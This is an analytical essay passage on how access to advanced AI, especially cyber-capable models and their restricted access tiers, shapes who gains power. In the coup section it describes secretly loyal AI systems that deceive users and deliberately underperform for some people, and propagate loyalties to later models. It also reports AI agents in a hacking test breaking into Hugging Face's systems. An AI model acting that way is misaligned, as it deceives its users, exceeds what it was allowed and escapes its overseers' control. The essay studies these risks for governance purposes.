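People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even if they put in little time and effort, which is less encouraging for workers' bargaining power. An employer may conclude that a less educated worker with AI can replace a more educated one, but may also wonder what the less educated worker adds. The same result could therefore raise some workers' pay for a while and be an early sign that they will be replaced. Sharp and colleagues similarly doubt that the gains less experienced workers get from using AI as a tool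 will last through a shift to agents that run whole workflows.

In Kenya, the same AI tool seems to have helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs and gave a random group access to a business adviser that ran on GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they chose to follow.

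This may explain why the Kenyan and Argentine results differ. The Argentine task included all the information needed and required only a written reply, so a good draft from the assistant completed most of it. A Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide whether a plausible suggestion, such as a price cut, suited their shop. The assistant could not supply this judgement, and shopkeepers who already had it benefited most. Later models may give better advice, but owners would still have to recognise which advice was good, unless the AI made the decisions.

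Studies of other groups also differ on who gains most from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which novices and less skilled workers resolved roughly 30 to 34% more issues per hour with AI and the most experienced gained little. They also cite research on more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains were concentrated among experienced developers. In the field experiments reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), smaller sellers on an online retail platform often seemed to gain more than larger ones, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

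AI seems to help people start businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared small areas before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Areas that already had a lot of AI activity gained about five more new firms per quarter than would otherwise be expected. The whole increase came from small firms, while the number of new large firms fell. The areas with a lot of AI activity may have differed in other ways that began to matter at the same time, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised experiment.

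More small firms would spread economic power only if some of them could compete with large ones. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that generative AI brought in many more solo founders, but that teams still founded most of the top ventures. A thousand new one-person firms may make their owners more independent without taking much business from the market leader.

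All of these studies concern people who had the tool or could easily get it, but use varies with income. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tended to use Claude about 0.7% more per working-age person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, analyses Anthropic's own data differently and disputes this link for middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income may therefore mainly explain differences in use between the richest and poorest countries.

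The gap between countries has recently widened a little. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the 20 countries that use Claude most accounted for 48% of use adjusted for population in February 2026, up from 45% in the previous report. But within the United States, the share of the five leading states fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. The figures cover only Anthropic's products, so a country could appear to lag because its people prefer a competitor's model.

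Skill at using AI could also preserve an early lead. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. But Claude rated which conversations succeeded, and early users who found it useless had probably stopped using it. Even if practice explained the whole difference, newer users could presumably catch up in time, which is harder for people who lack money or data.

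### Attack and defence with the same tools

In a contest, a tool's effect depends on how much it helps each side against the other. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) starts from a result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe about software flaws. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed, so the defender has to find them all. More investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when both invest little, but it helps the defender when both invest heavily, because an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws and the defender can eventually find nearly all of them.

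A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equally good tools, and the defender fixes every flaw they find. If the tools find 10% of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 left to exploit. That number rises to 25 when the tools find 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Giving everyone better tools can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, even though access is equal throughout.

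The calculation probably understates defenders' chances in one respect, because two sides using the same model would tend to find the same flaws. A defender that searches its software before releasing it can remove many of them before any attacker sees it. For example, Google's AI found a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the flaw was fixed before release. But one remaining flaw may be enough for a break-in, so a defender that finds 90% of them may still be vulnerable.

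The calculation overestimates how many flaws defenders fix in time. Suppose the defender fixes only a third of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The attacker then has about 10 usable flaws when both sides find 10%, 42 when they find 50%, and 63 when they find 90%. If an organisation fixes in time fewer than half of the flaws it finds, improving both sides' tools always gives the attacker more usable flaws.

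Murphy and Stone think many organisations are in roughly this position. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year. These figures suggest that many firms would be slow to use a better defensive tool, but they don't show how many flaws stay open, because a business without a policy may still update promptly.

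Until recently, neglecting security could be a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce and had to do much of the work themselves, so they chose targets that were likely to pay. A small manufacturer with poor security could be left alone because nobody had time to attack it. If AI makes each attack much less work, the same manufacturer becomes worth attacking, even though its security is no worse. It could use the same AI to defend itself, but Murphy and Stone observe that such companies usually increase their spending only after a successful attack.

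How this affects the concentration of power depends on who the attackers and victims are. The largest technology companies already have staff who can use a new tool to make repairs, so they would pull further ahead of slower organisations. Smaller firms could protect themselves by moving more of their work onto those companies' services, but this would make them more dependent on those companies. But slow organisations can also be very powerful. If small groups could break into a badly defended ministry, a capability that favours attackers might take power away from the state, as Orwell thought the musket had done.

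Power is harder to equalise between a government and its opponents. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government. Protesters might have the same model as the police, but they would not have the police's cameras, phone records or power to make arrests. A law that stopped the police from obtaining phone records would help the protesters more than a better model would.

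## How access, model behaviour and oversight decide who gains

The same AI model can give some customers much more help than others. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation. Under the safeguards for ordinary customers, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. Under the settings for approved defenders, 46 attempts were blocked at some point and four succeeded. Under the settings for approved teams that simulate attacks, none were blocked and 34 succeeded.

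Only the safeguards changed between these tests. Shanghai AI Lab instead kept the attacker and the tools the same and changed the model. Success at a hacking challenge isn't the same as power, but the results show that a list of a model's capabilities may be a poor guide to what a particular customer can do with it.

### What access consists of

Access has several parts, including permission to use a model and which version the customer gets, and someone can have one without the others. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that allow Anthropic to release it more broadly, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Access and model behaviour overlap here, because a company that chooses a customer's version also chooses what the model will refuse to do for them.

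The version of a model that customers can use can matter more than their level of approval. OpenAI offers two levels of approval for security work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for customers with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training for customers with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue helps with other work, such as analysing malware, but it made almost no difference for these techniques.

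Some customers receive a model's results but cannot direct it freely. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a service in which Mythos reports the flaws it finds to developers and suggests patches, but rejects requests to carry out an attack.

Permission is also of limited use without the money to run the model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers. A volunteer with the same permission and $1,000 could pay for less than a thousandth of that search. Companies can narrow this gap by giving usage away, but they then choose who gets free usage as well as who gets permission. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing,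 and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

Early access is valuable even if everyone gets the model eventually. Many Glasswing partners had used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced the programme, so they could start fixing vulnerabilities before most attackers had a comparable tool. If AI progress speeds up, the same delay will leave latecomers further behind.

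Customers who use a model on the developer's servers can also lose access to it, as happened in 2026 to organisations that relied on Claude Mythos 5. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer later decides.

Whoever sets all these terms has power over the people who depend on them. Two security firms with the same access today are in different positions if only one can count on keeping it.

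### Loyalty and exclusive access in a coup

Forethought's April 2025 report on coups is about a much more extreme use of AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, well beyond anything available at the time. They think such systems could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Their three risk factors are singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

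An AI workforce has a *singular loyalty* if it openly serves one leader or a small group. Such loyalty is mainly a matter of model behaviour, but it becomes dangerous only once a government or army deploys these systems in place of people who could refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to obey every order by default, because outsiders will look closely at anything an army deploys. But in one of their scenarios, a government under threat rushes to deploy robot soldiers that will follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, although nobody designed them for a coup. Replacing part of the army might be enough for a coup, since past ones have succeeded with a few battalions.

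An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve its users but works, undetected, for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. In 2025, building a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed would have been very hard because it took so much technical work. If AI did that work, an executive could have each generation of models build the same loyalty into the next, until models with that loyalty controlled weapons. Auditors might miss it if their own AI was weaker than the company's or if they couldn't see the training data. Detection methods will also improve, so it is uncertain whether secret loyalties will become harder to find.

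*Exclusive access* is dangerous only because of what the AI can do. If everyone had these capabilities, different groups could keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow both between AI companies and inside them. In 2025 many AI company employees could use versions of the models that rarely refused requests. As models become more dangerous, a company may take these versions away from its staff for safety reasons while its chief executive still demands unrestricted use without monitoring. Once AI does the research, fewer human researchers will need the best models for their work. Restrictions that look like caution could therefore leave one person with far more capability than anyone else. That person could hack into the government's robot army, so they might not need a loyal one of their own.

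These factors can also produce one another. An executive whose AI workforce obeys only them could order it to build secret loyalties into the next model, and there would be no human employee to report the order. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army. A secretly loyal model could create exclusive access by doing its best work for one person and deliberately underperforming for everyone else.

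In the worked example, capability one left the concentration index at 0.22 when all seven actors had it. If it secretly worked only for the large actor, the index would rise to 0.357, the same as under exclusive access, even though all seven actors would still appear to have it on equal terms.

A single remedy is unlikely to be enough, and Davidson and colleagues recommend several. They want companies to train models to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and they want outside auditors to check for such loyalties. They also recommend that armies develop their systems with AI from more than one company, and that no individual command enough of these systems to stage a coup. A determined leader might remove many of these protections.

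What a model should refuse is also hard to define, since lobbying, for example, is legal but can be a step towards seizing power. Companies may therefore need to keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions. This works only if the person reading the logs doesn't answer to the person whose use is logged. The scenarios are invented, so they show how the risk factors could combine, but not how likely that is.

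Davidson and colleagues would like AI's skill at strategy and general intellectual work to reach many people, ideally including the public. But before powerful hacking capabilities spread, they want people to use them to secure AI companies, governments and essential infrastructure, while several others closely monitor that use. Anthropic and OpenAI tried something similar in 2026, at least for the defensive work.

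### Who got Mythos and Astra

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before making such models widely available.

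According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

OpenAI had begun a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company decided to check who was making a request because the wording may not reveal its purpose, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued. It also had a separate invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more permissive models. In April, OpenAI planned to extend Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, a more open approach than Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

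The two companies' rules have since become more alike. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered reduced safeguards on other models, and created three tiers. The table combines Help Net Security's description of these tiers with OpenAI's rules at the end of November.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and checking flaws | Security teams that protect their own systems; open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws may also qualify |
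| Anthropic: Red Team Access | The same work, plus authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Company and government testing teams and specialist firms, but not individuals |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids and flight software | A limited group of organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches | Approved adults, companies and governments |
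| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests and research on flaws | Approved businesses, and individuals only by exception |

Independent researchers most clearly lose out under these rules, because neither company lets them apply for the tiers that cover simulated attacks, however skilled they are. OpenAI seems to have become stricter about this, since in August it described both of its tiers as available to approved individuals.

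Paying doesn't guarantee approval either. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours a firm whose software protects millions of people over a dentist who wants to protect patient records. That may be the best use of limited places, but it leaves the dentist relying on the firm. OpenAI also lets approved partners build its cyber models into their own products and services, which ordinary Daybreak customers are not allowed to do. More people benefit from the models this way, but the partners also get to decide who can use them.

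Early choices about who gets access have also lasted. In October, existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more tightly than its earlier models. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general instruction. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned to release Astra with safeguards against such work and to offer the advanced functions first to a small group of testers and later through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations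 responsible for critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name.

By the end of November, Blue alone still did not unlock these functions. Customers got Astra's standard safeguards unless their organisation also had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red. An independent researcher with Blue could therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from Astra. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research, and offered it first to selected Red customers, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

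Giving a capability to a vetted group concentrates power less than giving it to a single holder, but it can still concentrate power more than if nobody had it. Suppose the large actor in the worked example and three of the six small ones have capability one. The index is then (64 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 1)/289 = 0.273, compared with 0.357 if only the large actor has it and 0.22 if nobody does. The three small actors outside the group each fall from a 10% share to about 6%, although their own abilities haven't changed. If only the three small actors in the group had the capability, the index would fall to 0.183. It therefore matters a great deal that Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's largest companies.

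### Whether a company should choose the defenders

Anthropic's main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before other companies release similar models. It expected many AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. The forecast seems to have been about right, since OpenAI had Astra by September, but OpenAI restricted its model too.

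Glasswing partners used their head start to confirm at least 129,000 flaws in their own systems between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to Help Net Security. More than 33,000 of these are rated critical or high severity.

This has made people safer only to the extent that flaws have been fixed. Garrity's count of 217 fixes suggests that repairs have lagged badly, though companies may have repaired their own systems without announcing it. Defenders can also do a lot without restricted models. Users of Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

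The strongest reason not to release everything is that attackers would get the same head start. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Outsiders have verified little of this so far. But if the claim is right, a criminal gang or a small state with $1.2 million to spend could have used the model to make many of the same discoveries and kept them secret. The earlier calculation about attack and defence suggests that giving both sides better tools helps attackers wherever defenders find flaws but fix fewer than half of them in time.

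Some security researchers reply that attackers already have good tools. They say Daybreak Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against people who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. This objection is stronger the closer open models come to the restricted ones in capability. Refusing to help a defender find a flaw protects nobody if an attacker's model can already find it, but may keep attackers from discovering the flaw if only Mythos or Astra can find it.

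In July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a broader objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He thinks people have paid too little attention to the danger of letting a few private companies decide who can work with the most advanced AI. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he doesn't want openness at all costs. But he doubts that secrecy makes AI safer, because fields such as medicine and aviation became safer when many people could look for mistakes and challenge one another.

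Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make the company's AI give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Researchers could challenge the policy only because they found out about it, and Anthropic reversed it after they objected. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". The policy was far milder than the secret loyalties in the coups report, but it used a similar technique, since a model would have underperformed for some users without telling them.

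Konwinski writes mostly about researchers and doesn't discuss Glasswing. He compares AI with the internet, which flourished because its designers let anyone build on it without permission. The comparison is more useful for understanding innovation than security. Open protocols also let attackers connect, but they don't search other people's computers for flaws, as an AI model can.

He proposes a research commons with its own advanced computing, funded by public and philanthropic money and open to leading scientists from many institutions. Someone would still have to decide whom to admit, but a researcher whom Anthropic had turned down could apply there instead. Two companies already vet researchers separately, which helps a little, though it helps independent researchers less because both companies exclude them from much of the same work.

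Even if access should be restricted, the seller may be the wrong party to restrict it. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it may be tempted to favour large customers. This conflict of interest isn't evidence of abuse, but outsiders would struggle to detect abuse because OpenAI won't name its testers and Anthropic's launch announcement named only eleven of Glasswing's outside members.

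Most of the oversight in these programmes covers customers. Organisations that use Mythos must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky, and a customer may not be able to tell whether others get the same refusals. But vetting and monitoring customers does not cover the developer's own use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI itself was running in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models.

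### Governments as customers and gatekeepers

If an elected government decided who got access, voters could at least remove the people making the decisions. The US government already has some influence over access. Anthropic worked with it before expanding Glasswing in June, and SecurityWeek reported in August that the company was continuing to widen access alongside government partners. Since October, Anthropic has also reviewed every application for Specialized Access with the government. A foreign power company that wants this tier may therefore need both Anthropic and the US government to agree.

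The US government can also cut off access. Anthropic's page for Mythos includes a notice that Mythos 5 had become unavailable and a later one announcing the end of export controls on it, which presumably caused the interruption. Anthropic then restored access for "a set of US organizations" after the government approved. Glasswing had already expanded to more than fifteen countries, but the notice mentions only American organisations. A government that decides on national security grounds has a reason to put its own country's defenders first.

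The same government also wants the capability for itself. It was among Astra's first testers. By 30 November, verified security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) presents this access as a way to find and repair flaws. But the NSA is reportedly using Mythos for attacks, and an agency that relies on unrepaired flaws may want fewer people to look for them.

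The agency may never have kept an applicant out. But the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process would be a poor safeguard against this, because it doesn't cover decisions about who may search for flaws.

Moving all the decisions from companies to a president could concentrate power further. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup, and they want legislatures as well as executive branches to have the technical expertise to oversee AI companies. They also see some value in letting companies set terms for governments. A contract can limit how officials use a model, and the government can't rewrite it alone. However, a government that can block a company's exports has considerable leverage in negotiations.

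In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for large security projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could also publish its criteria for access, hear appeals and review the government's use along with everyone else's. But developers could still switch off the models, so they would have to agree to follow the body's decisions or be required to by law.

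## How a capability influences who gets to hold it

Features of a capability help determine who ends up with it, so we can't freely change who holds a technology while keeping the technology the same, as we do in the case for access. Hitler gained a national radio network when he became chancellor because the German state ran one, and states run such networks partly because they are expensive to build and useful to governments. If this is common, access is partly an effect of the capability, and we could predict some of the effect of access from the capability itself.

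A capability can influence who has access to it in at least four ways. Fewer people can supply it if it is expensive, people have grounds for restricting it if it is dangerous, people in power buy it if it is useful to them, and it spreads further if it is easy to copy.

### The cost of building and running a model

Very few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model, so a capability that only such a model has will start out with very few suppliers. But later developers can nearly match a leading model with much less computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's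 index of general capability, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but it would have to be about eleven times too high for Kimi K2.5 to have needed as much computation.

Running costs can fall quickly too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of running two models on security tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

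Orwell expected the atom bomb's price to limit it to a few states for a long time. An AI capability can spread much faster, from a handful of companies to a hobbyist's computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year.

Cost also limits suppliers more than users. In November 2026 an OpenAI researcher pointed out that people could use GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. High training costs can therefore concentrate what Barnett calls development while leaving everyday control widely spread.

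### Danger as a reason for restriction

Developers may give only a few people access to a capability because it is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Mythos and Astra because those models were so good at breaking into other people's computers. Developers would have no such reason to vet the users of a model that could only write poetry.

The danger a model poses is also a reason to keep it closed. AISI points out that once a company publishes the parameters, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model.

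But danger affects access only through people's decisions, and people decide differently. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, it helped develop exploits without refusing, according to The Decoder. Governments don't necessarily step in. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, it leaves out the models that a company can't withdraw after release.

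### What Chinese police bought after protests

People in power have the money and the motive to buy tools that help them keep it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how this works for facial-recognition AI in China in *AI-tocracy*. They collected records of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news articles worldwide. They also searched nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between public security agencies, such as police departments, and facial-recognition AI companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang Province, called for a system that covered at least 30 million people.

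Prefectures (the administrative level below provinces) with high unrest may differ from quiet ones in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture with itself over time, while allowing for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests the police were mostly responding to it rather than preparing for it.

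Something else, such as a local economic crisis, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used the weather as a source of chance variation. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a particular prefecture would have some too. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations, and the researchers then estimated how purchases responded to the predicted unrest. The main estimates were larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 random starting points was 0.24. The effect is probably real, but the lower estimates seem a safer guide to its size.

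The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying the AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a modest example of machines doing security work that governments used to need people for. Kulveit and colleagues expect this change to weaken an important restraint on rulers.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most were often the ones with the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually leads to unrest. Its effect was about a quarter smaller where the police already had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which counts against the explanation that better-run local governments buy more technology and have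 less unrest. However, only the weather varied by chance. Police forces that bought more AI may also have become more repressive in other ways, although controlling for past police hiring hardly changed the result.

The purchases also seem to have helped the companies. In the two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of public body in a place with similar unrest.

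The evidence that police contracts help more than other government contracts is weaker. In a version of the analysis that adjusts for the sizes of the company and the contract, the extra gain from a police contract falls from about ten products to four and is no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues reply that this version adjusts for too much, because a contract helps a company partly through the money it brings.

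If they are right, a capability influences who gets it, and those who get it influence how it develops. The police bought facial recognition because it was useful to them, and their money and data helped companies develop more of it. The companies also sold to shops and foreign buyers, so the police did not have exclusive access. But the police could still gain more from the software because they had cameras and powers of arrest.

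Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. They inferred a political motive from the timing of contracts and never observed why an agency signed one. According to Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, they mentioned Russia as another country where the same cycle might develop and were also studying China's exports of the technology. But *AI-tocracy* tests only one technology in one country. Where courts and elections constrain the police, the same protests might lead to fewer purchases, or to the same purchases followed by a lawsuit.

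The study also can't show whether governments will have the same influence over newer, more general systems. Facial recognition benefits from data that governments collect, and the police are an obvious customer for it. A language model has potential customers in nearly every industry, so its developer may have less reason to build what the police want.

### How soon copies follow

A trained model is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with training it. People can get a copy if the developer publishes the parameters or someone steals them. They can also imitate the model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

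Epoch AI measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of around three months. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening.

For cyber tasks, AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tests of particular hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because there were fewer simulated networks than short tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2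 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Later results suggest this caution was sensible. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American test but was still far behind the leading American models.

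Estimates of the general lag differ more. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. About a week earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. It also cited a general index on which the best public model scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Both reports could be roughly right, because a model only three months behind could still be much less capable if closed models improved a great deal in that time.

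### When a few months are enough

Exclusive access is temporary if other actors get the capability after a lag. In the worked example, the concentration index falls back from 0.357 to 0.22 when the six small actors get capability one, four months after the large actor, if nothing else has changed.

The outcome is different if the large actor uses those months to gain something that it keeps afterwards. Suppose each month of exclusive access permanently adds 0.25 to its starting weight of 4, perhaps because it wins long contracts or fills public offices with its allies. Once everyone has the capability, all the weights double, so only the lasting gains still affect the shares:

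| Months of exclusive access | Large actor's lasting share | Index after everyone has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.256 |
| 7 | 49% | 0.283 |
| 9 | 51% | 0.300 |

After nine months, the large actor can outvote all the others combined, even though they now have the same capability. The monthly gain is invented, but the example shows how a few extra months could make a temporary advantage decisive.

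The large actor might need less than four months. While it alone has the capability, it has 57% of the votes and could use them to change the rules. The Nazis outlawed every other party within months of gaining control of German radio, so giving their opponents airtime after that would have come too late. Similarly, an agency that breaks into a network through a secret flaw can leave itself another way in that may still work after the flaw is repaired. By contrast, a company that attracts customers with a better chatbot may lose them as soon as its competitors catch up.

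A holder can also keep renewing its lead. If the large actor always gets its next doubling just as the small ones copy its last, it stays one doubling ahead, and the index stays at 0.357 even though no capability remains exclusive for long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had Mythos 5.2 by the end of November. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview by then would not have matched Mythos 5.2. A short lag is therefore reassuring only if the leading company stops improving its models or further improvements stop mattering.

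Defenders can also benefit from a temporary lead, since a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers get better tools. But the repair has to reach users in time, because a published repair can show an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which the developers had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

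### Different capabilities, different likely holders

On the average reading, whether a capability is "power-concentrating" depends on how likely each access regime is. The earlier calculation used the same probabilities for both capabilities, but a capability's cost, danger, usefulness and ease of copying can change those probabilities.

Suppose two capabilities each double the weight of whoever holds them. The first is cheap, fairly safe and easy to copy, so there is a 0.2 chance that only the large actor will have it, a 0.7 chance that everyone will, and a 0.1 chance that only the small actors will. The second is costly, dangerous, hard to copy and attractive to the police, and the chances are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The average changes in the index are:

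- Cheap capability: 0.2 × 0.137 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.064) = +0.021
- Costly capability: 0.8 × 0.137 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.064) = +0.103

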